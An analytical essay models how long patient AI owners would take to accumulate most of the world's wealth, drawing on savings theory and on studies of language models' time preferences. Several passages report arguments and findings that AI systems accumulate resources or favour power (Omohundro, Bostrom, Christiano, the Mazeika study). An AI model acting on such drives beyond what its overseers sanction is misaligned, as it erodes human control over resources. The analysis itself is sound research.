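Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model "artificial labour", which does the work of people but, like a machine, has an owner who can buy more of it. Capital owners, workers and owners of artificial labour each save at their own rate. More artificial labour always adds to the savings that do not come from workers. It lowers human labour income if it is a close enough substitute for human work, and otherwise raises that income. So AI owners that work could in principle raise the wages from which people save. Edhan and Hellman add that automation may depend on workers' savings for a while. They define "breakaway" as the point at which capital and artificial labour generate enough savings to pay for further automation by themselves.

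In Wossnig's simulation, a foreign company owns the AI that a country uses and collects a licence fee worth about an eighth of the country's output. This steady extra income lets foreign owners gradually acquire about 70% of the country's capital, or nearly all of it if the fee rises as automation spreads. The foreign company is a reasonable stand-in for an AI that owns capital because, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes, it makes no difference to the country's own people whether the gains go to foreigners or to autonomous AI. But the fee depends on control of the technology, so an AI without a patent or some other advantage over competitors could not charge it.

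### Gifts and a head start

People might also create AI owners on purpose, for example by leaving money to a trust with no human beneficiary. If people gave away 0.1% of their wealth each year like this, the first year's gifts would be about twice what AI owners reinvested from their own income, and AI owners would hold half of all wealth after 151 years. Even if AI owners were no thriftier than people, the same gifts would bring their share to half in about 680 years, because none of the wealth would return to people.

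The starting share matters less than one might expect. At a 5% return, an owner that starts with 10% of all wealth reaches half of it 137 years sooner than one that starts with 1%, and each tenfold reduction below 1% adds about 132 years. An owner that starts with a trillionth of the world's wealth would need nearly 1,600 years to reach half at a 5% return, but only 158 at a 50% return. At the higher return, starting with ten times as much wealth shortens the time by about 13 years.

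Still, an early advantage never fades in this formula. An AI owner that starts with twice as much wealth as another and behaves identically will always have twice as much. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, observes that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on today's world. He thinks AI may change this, and that the distribution soon after human-level AI could have very long-lasting consequences. He also calls his own simplest model of accumulation "naïve (and empirically untenable)", and much the same warning applies to this formula because it assumes constant rates and no shocks.

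### One owner or many

Splitting an AI owner into a thousand smaller ones does not change total wealth. Each would start with a thousandth of the money, which would grow at the same 4.75% a year. Likewise, an AI that makes a million copies of itself is no richer unless the copies bring in new money. Splitting would change the total only if it changed the growth rate, for instance because large funds earn better returns than small ones.

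The number of owners changes the risk. A single owner with a 1% chance each year of losing everything has only about a 7% chance of surviving 263 years. A thousand owners who faced the same risk independently would together lose about 1% of their wealth a year, fairly predictably.

The time AI owners take to reach half of all wealth also depends on whether they all save at the same rate. Suppose half of the AI wealth belongs to owners who reinvest 95% and half to owners who reinvest only 60%, as people do. Putting the average, 77.5%, into the formula gives 525 years. The correct answer is about 302, because the thriftier AI owners come to hold nearly all of the AI wealth, so its growth rate approaches theirs.

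People who save as much as the AI owners would also gain a larger share of wealth, which could limit the AI share. If a tenth of human wealth belonged to people who also reinvested 95% of their returns, and whose heirs did the same, their wealth would grow as fast as the AI owners'. The AI share would then never rise above about 9%, and most wealth would eventually belong to those thrifty families. AI owners could still overtake them by earning a higher return. If AI owners earned 6% and everyone else earned 5%, the AI owners would hold half of all wealth after about 250 years.

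## Does economic theory say the most patient owner ends up with everything?

In one standard model, the most patient household ends up with all the capital, although everyone else keeps their wages. That result depends on returns falling as capital piles up and on labor staying useful, and full automation would change both.

The idea dates back to 1928, when Frank Ramsey asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed at first that the nation cared equally about all generations, because he thought it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyment less than earlier enjoyment. But he knew that families do this, so he also gave each family a discount rate, ρ, which is how much less it values consumption for each year of delay. A patient family has a low ρ. At a discount rate of 3%, a good dinner a century from now counts for about a twentieth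 as much as one tonight.

On the last page of the paper, Ramsey imagined families that live forever and differ only in their discount rates. He concluded they would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Bliss was his name for the point where more income brings no more enjoyment. Families whose discount rate was below the return on capital would save until they reached it. The others would spend their capital and then borrow, until they could barely stay alive after paying the interest.

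Ramsey only sketched this argument. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) proved a version of it for the kind of growth model economists now use. His households cannot borrow against future wages, and they always want to consume more, so they never reach bliss. The thrifty class therefore contains only the household with the lowest discount rate, or several households if they tie.

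Suppose a patient owner has a discount rate of 1%, everyone else has a rate of 3%, and capital earns 5%. The number of workers is fixed and technology does not improve.

1. At 5%, waiting pays for everybody, so both groups save. The capital stock grows while the number of workers does not, so the return falls, as it did for the owners of hammers.
2. When the return reaches 3%, it only just makes up for most people's impatience, and they have no further reason to postpone spending. The patient owner still does, and continues to save.
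3. The return drops below 3%. Most people now prefer spending their capital to keeping it, and the patient owner buys what they sell.
4. The return reaches 1%, and the patient owner stops adding to its capital. Nobody else has any left.

At the end of this process, the patient owner spends all its capital income each year, apart from replacing what wears out, because at a 1% return it no longer gains by waiting. The others spend their wages, which are higher than at the start because there is more capital per worker. If wages are 60% of all income, people without capital still receive that 60%. They have lost all their wealth, but their living standard has fallen by a much smaller proportion.

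### Without wages

Full automation removes the wages, and what happens next depends on whether the return still falls.

In the simple model of full automation from the first section, the return on capital stays constant, so the process above never reaches its second step. If capital earns 5% forever, households with a discount rate of 3% keep saving and growing richer forever. The patient owner's wealth grows faster, so these households' share of total wealth would shrink, but they would not become poor. The economist Takashi Hayashi finds that, at a constant interest rate, households generally divide into those whose wealth grows without limit and those whose wealth shrinks to nothing or to a subsistence level. Which group people belong to depends on whether their discount rate is above or below the return, not on how patient the AI owners are.

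People fare worse in an economy without wages if the return on capital does fall, perhaps because land or energy runs short. Once the return drops below people's discount rate, it is too low to make waiting worthwhile, so they start to spend their capital, as in Becker's model. Without wages to live on, their income heads toward zero along with their wealth.

This counts as a choice in the model because the model treats a family as one person who lives forever. In a real family, the grandparents would enjoy the spending and the grandchildren would inherit too little to live on. Ramsey's calculation for a nation rules out the reverse problem by assuming that no later generation will selfishly consume what earlier ones saved. It also assumes that no war or earthquake will destroy those savings.

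### Saving as a choice

The formulas in the previous section took saving rates as given. Economists usually derive saving rates from preferences, which changes the answer a good deal.

An owner who has planned well cannot do better by moving a dollar of spending from this year to the next. Ramsey showed that this requires the value of an extra dollar of spending to fall at the rate r − ρ. How fast consumption must grow to bring that about depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Let γ measure this: if the owner spends 1% more, the value of one more dollar falls by γ%. A person with a high γ is soon satisfied, and an owner with a γ near zero would value the millionth server almost as much as the first. Then

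growth of consumption = (r − ρ)/γ

If the return is constant and there are no wages, wealth grows at the same rate as consumption. The owner's saving rate is that growth rate divided by the return:

s = (r − ρ)/(γ × r)

When γ = 1, a common assumption, this becomes very simple. The owner spends ρ times its wealth each year, whatever the return, and its wealth grows at r − ρ. If people and AI owners both have γ = 1 and earn the same return, the return drops out of the growth gap:

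d = (r − ρ_A) − (r − ρ_H) = ρ_H − ρ_A

If people have a discount rate of 3% and AI owners have one of zero, the AI owners' wealth grows three percentage points a year faster. AI owners that start with 1% of all wealth then need about 153 years to reach half of it. The time is the same whether capital earns 5% a year or earns 100% and the economy more than doubles every year.

Assuming fixed saving rates gives a very different result, because people then save the same share of their capital income whatever the return. At a 5% return, these preferences make people save 40% of their capital income and AI owners save all of it. The table compares what happens at higher returns if those two rates stay fixed and if people adjust theirs. In the last column, γ is 2 for people and still 1 for AI owners.

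| Return | People's saving rate when γ = 1 | Years until AI owners hold half, both with γ = 1 | Years if saving rates stay at 40% and 100% | Years if people have γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 153 | 153 | 115 |
| 10% | 70% | 153 | 77 | 71 |
| 50% | 94% | 153 | 15 | 17 |
| 100% | 97% | 153 | 8 | 9 |

If the return is 50%, someone who spends 3% of their wealth a year reinvests 94% of their income. The AI owner can't save a much larger share than that. So although very high returns make dilution fast when saving rates are fixed, they need not speed it up when people spend a fixed share of their wealth.

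They do speed it up if AI owners have a lower γ than people. In general the gap is

d = r × (1/γ_A − 1/γ_H) + ρ_H/γ_H − ρ_A/γ_A

and its first term grows with the return. People with γ = 2 save at most half of their capital income, however well saving pays, because they expect to be so much richer later that they would rather spend some of it now. Against them, an AI owner that reinvests everything gains about as fast as it does under fixed saving rates.

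The same term can also work against the AI owner. Suppose the owner is perfectly patient (a discount rate of zero) and has γ = 2, while people have a discount rate of 3% and γ = 1. At a 5% return, its wealth grows at 2.5% and people's at 2%. At a 10% return, its wealth grows at 5% and people's at 7%, so the more patient owner falls behind. In a fast-growing economy, how soon an owner feels it has enough (γ) therefore matters as much as its discount rate.

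Under the formula, an owner with a discount rate of exactly zero and γ = 1 spends none of its wealth in any year, so it saves for consumption that never happens. Ramsey avoided this by assuming that enjoyment has an upper limit. A discount rate of 0.1% also avoids it and lengthens the 153 years only to 158.

The 153-year figure holds even if the return changes over time, as long as everyone earns the same return, because an owner with γ = 1 and no wages spends a fraction ρ of its wealth each year whatever the return. A 50% return would have to change, since 153 years of it would multiply people's wealth by about 10^31. If physical limits ended the boom after total wealth had grown a thousandfold, the boom would last about 15 years, and AI owners would then hold only 1.5% of all wealth, compared with 31% in the earlier example with fixed saving rates. After the boom, their wealth would still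 grow three percentage points a year faster than people's, but this gain could now come out of people's existing wealth. At a return of 1%, people who spend 3% of their wealth a year lose half of it every 35 years.

### Risk and mistaken beliefs

The discussion so far assumes that every owner knows what its investments will earn. Economists who study markets with risk ask how patience and good judgment together affect who ends up with the wealth. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that businesses that act as if they maximize profits prosper and expand while the others lose resources, a process similar to natural selection. Lawrence Blume and David Easley named the general idea the market selection hypothesis.

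Blume and Easley (2006) proved a strong form of this claim in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*. Their traders live forever and can insure against or bet on every possible event (economists call such markets complete). Total income must also stay within fixed bounds, according to QuantEcon's online lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, which credits Alvaro Sandroni with a similar proof in 2000. Under these conditions, only a trader's discount rate and the accuracy of its beliefs determine whether it survives, meaning that its share does not shrink to zero.

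In simple cases, the effects of impatience and mistaken beliefs add up. Suppose the only uncertainty each year is whether the harvest will be good or bad, and the true chance of each is 50%. Somebody who puts the chance of a good harvest at 60%, and bets accordingly, loses ground as if their discount rate were two percentage points higher. At 65%, the effect is about 4.7 points. An AI owner with a discount rate of zero who believed the chance was 65% would eventually lose everything to people who discount at 3% and get the odds right. Blume and Easley also found that, other things equal, markets favor those who learn from evidence and did not rule out the truth at the start.

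A trader's attitude to risk doesn't affect survival in their model, but it does in an economy that keeps growing. According to Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, only the investor with the lowest "survival index" survives. The index rises with an investor's discount rate, with the errors in their beliefs and, if the economy is growing, with γ, which in these models also measures how much the investor dislikes risk. In the earlier example, the patient AI owner with γ = 2 has an index of twice the growth rate, and people with γ = 1 have an index of the growth rate plus 3%, so people win whenever the economy grows faster than 3% a year.

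If saving rates are equal, which owners survive depends on how they invest. Trammell and Patel discuss the Kelly rule, under which an investor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. This means choosing the investments with the highest long-run growth rate, which are often not the ones with the highest average return. For example, an investment that is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 40% each year earns 10% a year on average. But a good year and a bad year together turn $100 into $96, so an investor who starts with $100 and keeps all of it invested will typically have about $13 left after a century. An investor following the Kelly rule would instead invest about 42% of their wealth each year and hold the rest in cash, and their total wealth would typically grow by 2% a year.

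Trammell and Patel state, for a whole economy, that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, those who invest in roughly this way almost certainly end up with nearly everything. The rule matters most for risks that hit all investments together, because owners can diversify away the others. In the example, the difference between a good and a bad strategy is four percentage points a year, more than the advantage of a zero discount rate over one of 3%. Patient AI owners that gambled too much, or kept everything in cash, would lose the advantage their patience gave them.

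Among companies, selection may favor holding on to money for its own sake. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2008), describes a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms face uncertain earnings. A firm that maximizes the expected discounted value of its dividends is almost certain to fail at some point, because paying shareholders the dividends they want leaves less money to survive a bad year. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting forever, so after a long time nearly all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximize profits in this sense. An AI-run company with no shareholders would have nobody to pay dividends to, so it could easily be one of those survivors. The model gives some support to Patel's claim that the economy will select for a taste for reinvestment, though it is more about which firms last than about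 how much of the world they come to own.

These results describe the very long run. Investors who are less patient or have wrong beliefs can hold a lot of wealth for generations before they lose it.

### How impatient owners can keep a share

Becker's result is so extreme that economists have spent decades looking for reasons it fails in practice. Most of the reasons they found would be weaker under full automation.

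Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey let a household's discount rate depend on how well off it is. If getting richer makes a household less patient, a thrifty household's discount rate rises as it accumulates capital, and it stops accumulating when that rate equals the return on capital. Less patient households stop sooner, with less capital, but they keep some. This would protect people from AI owners that become less patient as they grow richer. The assumption is hard to reconcile with the fact that rich people save more than others, and an AI owner with a fixed goal might have no reason to become less patient.

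Pierre-Daniel Sarte showed in 1997 that a progressive income tax can have the same effect. Each household saves until its after-tax return equals its own discount rate. A more patient household accumulates more wealth, but this moves it into higher tax brackets, which eventually reduce its return enough to stop it from accumulating more. In an economy without growth, only a 100% bracket would stop an owner with a discount rate of zero. In a growing economy, a lower rate is enough, because the tax only has to keep the owner's wealth from growing faster than everyone else's. With γ = 1, a 10% return and 4% economic growth, a marginal rate of 60% would hold a perfectly patient owner's share of wealth steady, while a rate of 30% would do so for people who discount at 3%.

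A third reason is that people face risks they cannot insure against. In Becker's model, nobody loses a job or falls ill. People who face these risks keep some savings for emergencies even when the return is below their discount rate, so they never run their wealth down to zero. But they choose the size of this reserve to fit their own spending, perhaps enough to cover a year or two. If AI owners' capital keeps growing and people's spending does not keep up, the reserve will still become a negligible share of all wealth. Blume and Easley also found that their survival result can fail when markets are incomplete.

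Population growth can also allow less patient people to hold capital. In Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, new people keep arriving with no wealth, and existing households do not save on their behalf. The economy can settle with the most patient owning everything, as Becker found, or with less patient people also holding capital. A growing population needs more capital every year and the newcomers bring none, so the return has to stay high enough for existing owners to keep adding to theirs. That return may be high enough for less patient people to save too. Public debt, a subsidy to capital or even a tax on wages can move the economy from concentrated to shared ownership. Without wages, though, the newcomers would depend on gifts or public payments.

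Borovička (2013), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, finds an exception that concerns beliefs rather than patience. In most models, γ measures both an owner's dislike of risk and its reluctance to postpone consumption. Borovička separates the two. An investor who is too optimistic may then hold more of the risky assets and earn more on average, and may also save more because it expects high returns. Together these can make up for the losses from being wrong, so that the optimist either survives alongside the more accurate investor or ends up with everything. An overconfident AI owner might therefore outlast sensible people, or the reverse.

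The last exception is an owner large enough to affect the return on capital. Becker's patient household takes the return as given, which is a strange assumption for a household that owns all the capital. A single AI owner with most of the world's capital would notice that each new factory lowered the return on its others. It might stop building earlier, as a monopolist restricts output, and the return could stay high enough for people to keep some capital. If full automation keeps the return constant as capital grows, the owner no longer has this reason to hold back.

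### Owners who want wealth for its own sake

An owner does not need a low discount rate to behave like a patient one. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, a working paper on the investment boom in AI, the people who own capital enjoy being wealthy as well as spending. The return at which they are content to hold their wealth, in the long run, is

R = ρ/(1 + θ × W)

where W is their wealth and θ is the strength of their taste for it. If θ is zero, the return settles at ρ, as in Becker's model. If θ × W is 1 and their discount rate is 4%, it settles at 2%. The richer they get, the lower the return they will accept. This is the opposite of what Lucas and Stokey assumed, and it fits the saving habits of the rich better.

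In Caballero's model, AI is capital that does workers' tasks, up to a limit set by such things as data and electricity. As AI spreads, income shifts toward owners, who save a larger share of it than workers do, and the extra saving lowers the long-run interest rate. During the boom, the rate rises because firms compete for funds to build. Caballero cites a 2025 study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds fall around major AI releases, and he considers this consistent with his long-run prediction. His numbers are only illustrations, and the owners in his model are people, not AI systems.

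If AI owners enjoyed holding wealth for its own sake, the return on capital could fall below people's discount rate even if they discounted the future more heavily than people do. At a long-run return of 2%, for example, people who discount at 3% and do not care about wealth itself would spend their capital, while AI owners who discount at 4% but enjoy holding capital would keep theirs. Workers in Caballero's model have no assets to lose, and their wages rise as machines spread, although their share of income falls.

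### Patient values

Christiano makes the argument informally, without households or discount rates. He groups the world's resources by the values their owners act on, which can be anything from a moral theory to one person's self-interest. Owners whose values mostly concern the future invest, while others spend now. He argues that the spenders' share declines until extremely patient owners control almost everything, and that the distribution then stays the same unless some of those owners stop being patient.

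He notes that in the real world, saving rates are nowhere near 100% and long-term interests do not dominate the economy. He thinks this is because the most important resources have been people, and nobody who is rich today can control the people of the next generation. A patient founder cannot make the children who inherit his fortune patient. Machines may be different, since their makers could own them and largely determine what they do. If machines replace people as the main productive resource, he expects reality to come much closer to his simple model, and he worries that a large part of the world's resources could pass to machines with values alien to ours. He calls this plausible but far from certain.

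The argument applies to AI owners only to the extent that they pass on their patience. An AI system that updates itself or hands its assets to a successor model could become less patient, much as a family can when heirs take over. If 1% of the AI owners' wealth went each year to successors that spent it, that would have the same effect as adding one percentage point to the owners' discount rate. The growth gap in the 153-year example would fall from three percentage points to two, and AI owners would need about 230 years to hold half of all wealth.

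## Would AI owners save more than people?

Nobody has watched an AI owner for long enough to measure its saving rate, so the case for a high rate relies on arguments rather than data. There are fairly good reasons to think an AI owner could reinvest nearly everything, but weaker reasons to think it would.

### Reasons to expect thrift

An AI has few needs of its own, but that does not necessarily lead it to save. It could charge its customers less, or stop looking for work once it had covered its bills. People save partly because they expect to stop earning as they age. Trammell and Patel cite a finding that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent themselves if they had lived as long as they planned for. An AI that does not age avoids the costs of old age but also has no retirement to save for.

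Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 argued that more resources help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently intelligent system would accumulate them whatever it wanted. This explains why an AI would acquire money, but not why it would wait to spend it, which depends on its goal. An AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible, no matter when, gains by reinvesting its money first. An AI that wants to stop children dying of malaria has a strong reason to spend this year. An AI that only has to keep one museum open has little use for money beyond a safe reserve.

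The theorem prover is the extreme case because its γ, which measures how quickly extra spending loses value, is close to zero. It would reinvest everything as long as the return exceeded its discount rate, and spend everything once the return fell below that rate.

There is a little evidence on whether language models favor having more power. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes, used the choices to infer how each model ranked the outcomes, and checked whether outcomes that would give an AI more power ranked higher. The models moderately favored non-coercive power, and this preference did not increase with capability. More capable models tended to rank coercive power low.

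Trammell and Patel also expect that it may be much easier to commit an AI to a policy than to commit a person to one. Someone who resolves to reinvest 95% of his income has to keep the resolution every year and hope his children do the same, whereas a developer can copy a program exactly. But a developer could commit an AI to any policy this way, including giving everything away by 2040. The commitment also lasts only as long as the program does, and developers now replace their leading models every few months. People could get the same advantage by putting an AI in charge of a family trust, under rules that the heirs cannot change.

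The argument from survival can hold even if only a few AI owners are thrifty. Suppose AI owners hold 1% of all wealth, and a hundredth of that belongs to owners who reinvest 95% of their income, while the other AI owners save 60%, as people do. At a 5% return, AI owners would come to hold half of all wealth after about 525 years, compared with 263 if all of them reinvested 95%. At a 50% return, it would take about 53 years. This assumes that the thrifty owners stay thrifty and stay in business that long, and that thrifty people's wealth doesn't grow alongside theirs.

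### Upkeep and rivals

The economist Anton Korinek has worked out what an economy would look like if AI systems took part in it as people do. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, treats people and machines alike as entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that supply services such as labor in return. If N is the amount of one type of entity, adjusted for efficiency, next year's amount is

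N′ = G(x) × N

Here x is what each unit absorbs, and G is 1 when x just covers upkeep. People absorb food and machines absorb electricity, but Korinek says in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business) that the basic economic function is the same.

This equation has no separate saving decision. Economists normally count a person's dinner as consumption and a new server as investment, but a machine that runs on servers uses a new server as a person uses dinner, for upkeep or growth. Korinek applies this view to the American economy of 2018. People consumed $13.9 trillion, or 68% of output, while machines absorbed $3.6 trillion of investment, or 18%. He thinks the true figure for machines was much higher, because the accounts treat most spending on them as an ordinary business cost. People owned those machines, as they own the big technology companies he describes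 as early cases of artificial agents.

How to classify an AI owner's spending on computing depends on what the computing is for. Computing that helps it choose investments is a business cost, which is subtracted when calculating its income. Computing that makes it more productive is investment. Running a simulation that it values for its own sake is consumption, even though the electricity costs the same.

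Suppose an AI owner needs $40,000 of computing a year to keep running, and its capital returns 5% a year. With $1 million, it earns $50,000 and can reinvest 20% of that, much less than the 60% assumed for people. With $2 million it can reinvest 60%, and with $100 million, 99%. Upkeep therefore reduces the share of income that small AI owners can reinvest much more than it does for large ones, unless an owner's spending on itself grows with its wealth.

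Competition could keep many AI owners from accumulating much capital. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), Korinek describes an outcome in which machines earn exactly what it costs to maintain them, and people receive their own wages plus all the income from land and energy. He interprets this as either people owning everything, including the machines, or the machines being "emancipated but broke". An AI whose rivals can copy it cheaply could easily end up in the second situation, with nothing to save.

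An AI needs something besides ordinary labor to get out of it. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), a later talk by Korinek, mentions an initial endowment, superior productivity and "greater patience" as ways for AI agents to gain resources. He mentions patience only as an example and does not derive it as a result. He also argues that an economy in which machines produce only for other machines could function well, so machines would not need people as customers. In his model, if machines keep becoming more productive, human wages and population shrink toward zero unless AI agents have no property rights, machines have no use for the land and energy that go into people's goods, or machines need something that only human labor can provide.

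Rich AI owners might still spend much of their income on outdoing one another, for instance on lawyers, security and faster chips than they would otherwise need. If they spent 30% of their income this way, their saving rate would fall from 95% to 65%. At a 5% return, their wealth would then grow only 0.25 percentage points a year faster than people's, instead of 1.75, and they would take more than 1,800 years to reach half of all wealth, instead of 263. This assumes the rivalry lasts that long, but an owner that won early could stop spending on it.

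### Fear of losing the money

An owner that expects to lose its wealth has a reason to spend it now. If an AI owner with a discount rate of zero and γ = 1 thinks there is a 5% chance each year that a government will confiscate everything, it will spend 5% of its wealth a year, as if its discount rate were 5%. At a 5% return, its wealth would not grow even in years without a confiscation, and the wealth of people who discount at 3% would grow faster.

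An AI that expects to be replaced by a newer model won't necessarily save less. One that cares about its own consumption would want to spend its money before the replacement arrived. But if an AI cares about proving theorems, and the new model will use the money for that too, the old one loses nothing by leaving the money behind.

### What language models choose

In several experiments, researchers have asked language models to choose between money now and more money later. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they found the later sum that a model valued as highly as the immediate $1,000. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which means its discount rate was higher over short delays than over long ones. Human answers usually have this shape too. Among models whose answers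 were consistent enough to produce a curve, hyperbolic curves fitted the larger ones better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models put considerable weight on the future.

A hyperbolic curve can be steep or shallow, so its shape does not establish that. A hyperbolic chooser also tends to change its mind. It may plan to start saving next year, then prefer to spend when next year comes.

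Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard psychological questionnaire of 27 choices between a sum today and a larger one within about six months. It yields a number k, where $100 after D days is worth

100/(1 + k × D)

dollars today. For the people in the original study's control group, k was about 0.013. Two small Qwen models scored 0.0025 and 0.0016, and a Claude and a Gemini model also scored 0.0016. So $100 in 180 days was worth about $30 to the people and $69 to $78 to the models.

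The models look far more patient than people, but neither set of numbers can describe how anyone saves. Even someone who valued $100 in six months at $78 today would want a return of nearly 30% over those six months before agreeing to wait. Many people hold ordinary investments, which nobody who required that return would do.

The patience also disappeared under closer testing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues raised the later sum step by step to find where each Qwen model switched to waiting. The smaller model's typical k rose to 0.018, higher than the human figure. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing inflation. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that for most of the models it covers, including several that reason before answering, choices between an early sum and a later one did not change with the delay and the reward as consistent discounting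 requires.

Larger models do better on at least some of these tests. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, sometimes with a deadline of one to five years that only the first option could meet. Even with a deadline, one small Qwen model chose the second option about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose the option that met the deadline 95% to 100% of the time. This is evidence that these models can plan consistently, but not that they are patient.

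The most detailed numbers come from a study of financial advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 American adults write requests for advice on spending and investing. They put these requests to GPT-5.2 on behalf of simulated people, who followed the answers each year until old age. They then calculated which preferences would lead a rational planner to make the same choices. In three of the four cases below, the discount rate is negative, which means the planner would care more about next year's consumption than this year's.

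| Model and type of request | Implied discount rate | Implied γ | Saving rate of an owner with these preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, requests written by the public | −3.3% | 5.3 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, requests written by the public | −5.1% | 5.1 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, requests written by the public | −3.1% | 5.3 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2, structured request written by the researchers | 1.0% | 4.7 | 17% |

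The last column, which is not from the study, applies the formula s = (r − ρ)/(γ × r) to an owner with no wages and a safe return of 5%. People with a discount rate of 3% and γ = 1 would save 40%, so an AI owner that acted on the preferences in its own advice would save no more than they do. The AI owner is extraordinarily patient, but its high γ means that extra consumption soon adds little to its satisfaction. However, the estimate of γ depends partly on how much stock the models recommended, so it may reflect caution about risk more than how quickly the owner is satisfied.

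These answers are weak evidence of how an AI owner would behave, because the models were not choosing for themselves and no money changed hands. An AI owner would have to decide repeatedly over many years and live with the results. The advice also depended heavily on the request. A structured request moved GPT-5.2's implied discount rate by more than four points, more than the three-point difference that produced the 153-year example. Much of the advice repeats human rules of thumb. More than 98% of the withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended for retired people were at or below 4% of their assets, in line with a rule that human advisers have used since the 1990s.

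Developers can also change these dispositions deliberately. Rios-Sialer and colleagues adjusted a small Qwen model's internal activity while it ran, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a Llama model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%. An AI owner's saving rate may therefore depend mostly on who builds it and why. A person who sets up an AI owner to last for centuries will presumably make it thrifty, while a company that wants its agents to spend money on the company's services presumably will not.

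### Do people spend a share of income or of wealth?

Rich people save a larger share of their income than others do. Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes found in 2004 that American saving rates ranged from under 5% of income for the bottom fifth of earners to over 40% for the top 5%. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2016 that the wealthiest 1% of Americans had saved roughly 20% to 25% of their income over the past century, compared with about 3% for the bottom 90% by wealth. These rates are shares of total income, including wages, so they are not directly comparable with the 60% of capital income assumed earlier.

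The savers who matter for dilution are those who own the capital. Trammell and Patel report that the wealthiest 10% of American households own 93% of the public stock that households hold, and the bottom half own 1%. An AI owner would be competing mainly with the thriftiest people, not the average household.

Andreas Fagereng, Martin Holm, Benjamin Moll and Gisle Natvik found a different pattern in Norwegian tax records. When they left out gains in asset prices, rich and poor households saved about the same share of their income. When they included the gains, the rich saved a much larger share, because they owned the assets that rose in price and mostly kept them. The economists call this "saving by holding", and it requires no self-denial because the owner only has to keep the asset.

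But people do spend some of their gains. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek compared American counties whose residents owned different amounts of stock. After the market rose, employment and pay at businesses that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants, increased more in counties where residents owned more stock. From this they estimated that people spend about an extra 3.2 cents a year for each additional dollar of stock wealth.

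At a 5% return, 3.2 cents is 64% of the income on a dollar, so the estimate fits people who spend 64% of their capital income as well as it fits people who spend 3.2% of their wealth. As before, the difference matters most when returns are high. At a 50% return, an AI owner that starts with 1% of all wealth and spends nothing would hold half of all wealth after 14 years if people spent 64% of their capital income, or after 144 years if they spent 3.2% of their wealth.

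The Norwegian evidence favors the slower case. If high returns came as rising share prices, and people kept holding most of their gains, they would automatically reinvest more as returns rose. But people might behave differently under full automation. Share prices can rise without any increase in expected dividends, and people may hold on to such gains because they have no more to live on than before. Under full automation the extra income would be real, so they might spend more of it. Malcolm Baker, Stefan Nagel and Jeffrey Wurgler also found in 2007 that people spend dividends more readily than price gains, so saving might depend heavily on how companies paid their owners. And nobody has observed what people do when capital earns 50% year after year.

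### Heirs, trusts and advisers

Dividing an estate among children does not change how much people own in total, but it matters if the heirs together save less than a single heir would. A fortune of $1 million earning 5% pays $50,000 a year, which may leave one heir something to reinvest. Four heirs without wages who each need $20,000 a year to live on would spend $80,000 a year and use up the capital. Trammell and Patel expect that without wages, a family that spends its fortune will almost never recover it.

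Longer lives would probably raise human saving, because people tend to care more about their own later spending than about their heirs' spending. If each generation of heirs spent half of what it inherited, the family's wealth would grow 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly with inheritances every 30 years, but only 1.2 points more slowly with inheritances every 60 years. However, people who lived much longer would also have more years to spend money, and would unintentionally leave less behind.

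Trusts can prevent heirs from spending quickly, and Trammell and Patel think families will use them more as one generation's extravagance becomes more costly. Such a trust could save as much as an AI owner. The evidence on how well such arrangements have lasted comes from the history of long-lived owners.

AI advice could also lead people to save more. Choukhmane and colleagues cite surveys in which around half of American and British adults say they use language models for financial guidance. In every age group they surveyed, more than a fifth of people had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. Nearly all simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice had more than that by age 30, and they typically had over $1 million by 65. The simulation assumes people follow the advice, and the study did not test whether real people would. The advice also depends on having wages to save from,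 so under full automation it could not help somebody who started with nothing.

### Saving before the machines arrive

People might save much more as soon as they expect full automation, even if it is decades away. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that know AI will one day replace all human labor but not when. When it does, each household gets control of some of the AI labor, and richer households get more. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer on that day controls 10% more AI labor from then on. Every household therefore saves to get ahead of the others, but since they all do, none gets a larger share of the AI labor in return for the consumption it gave up.

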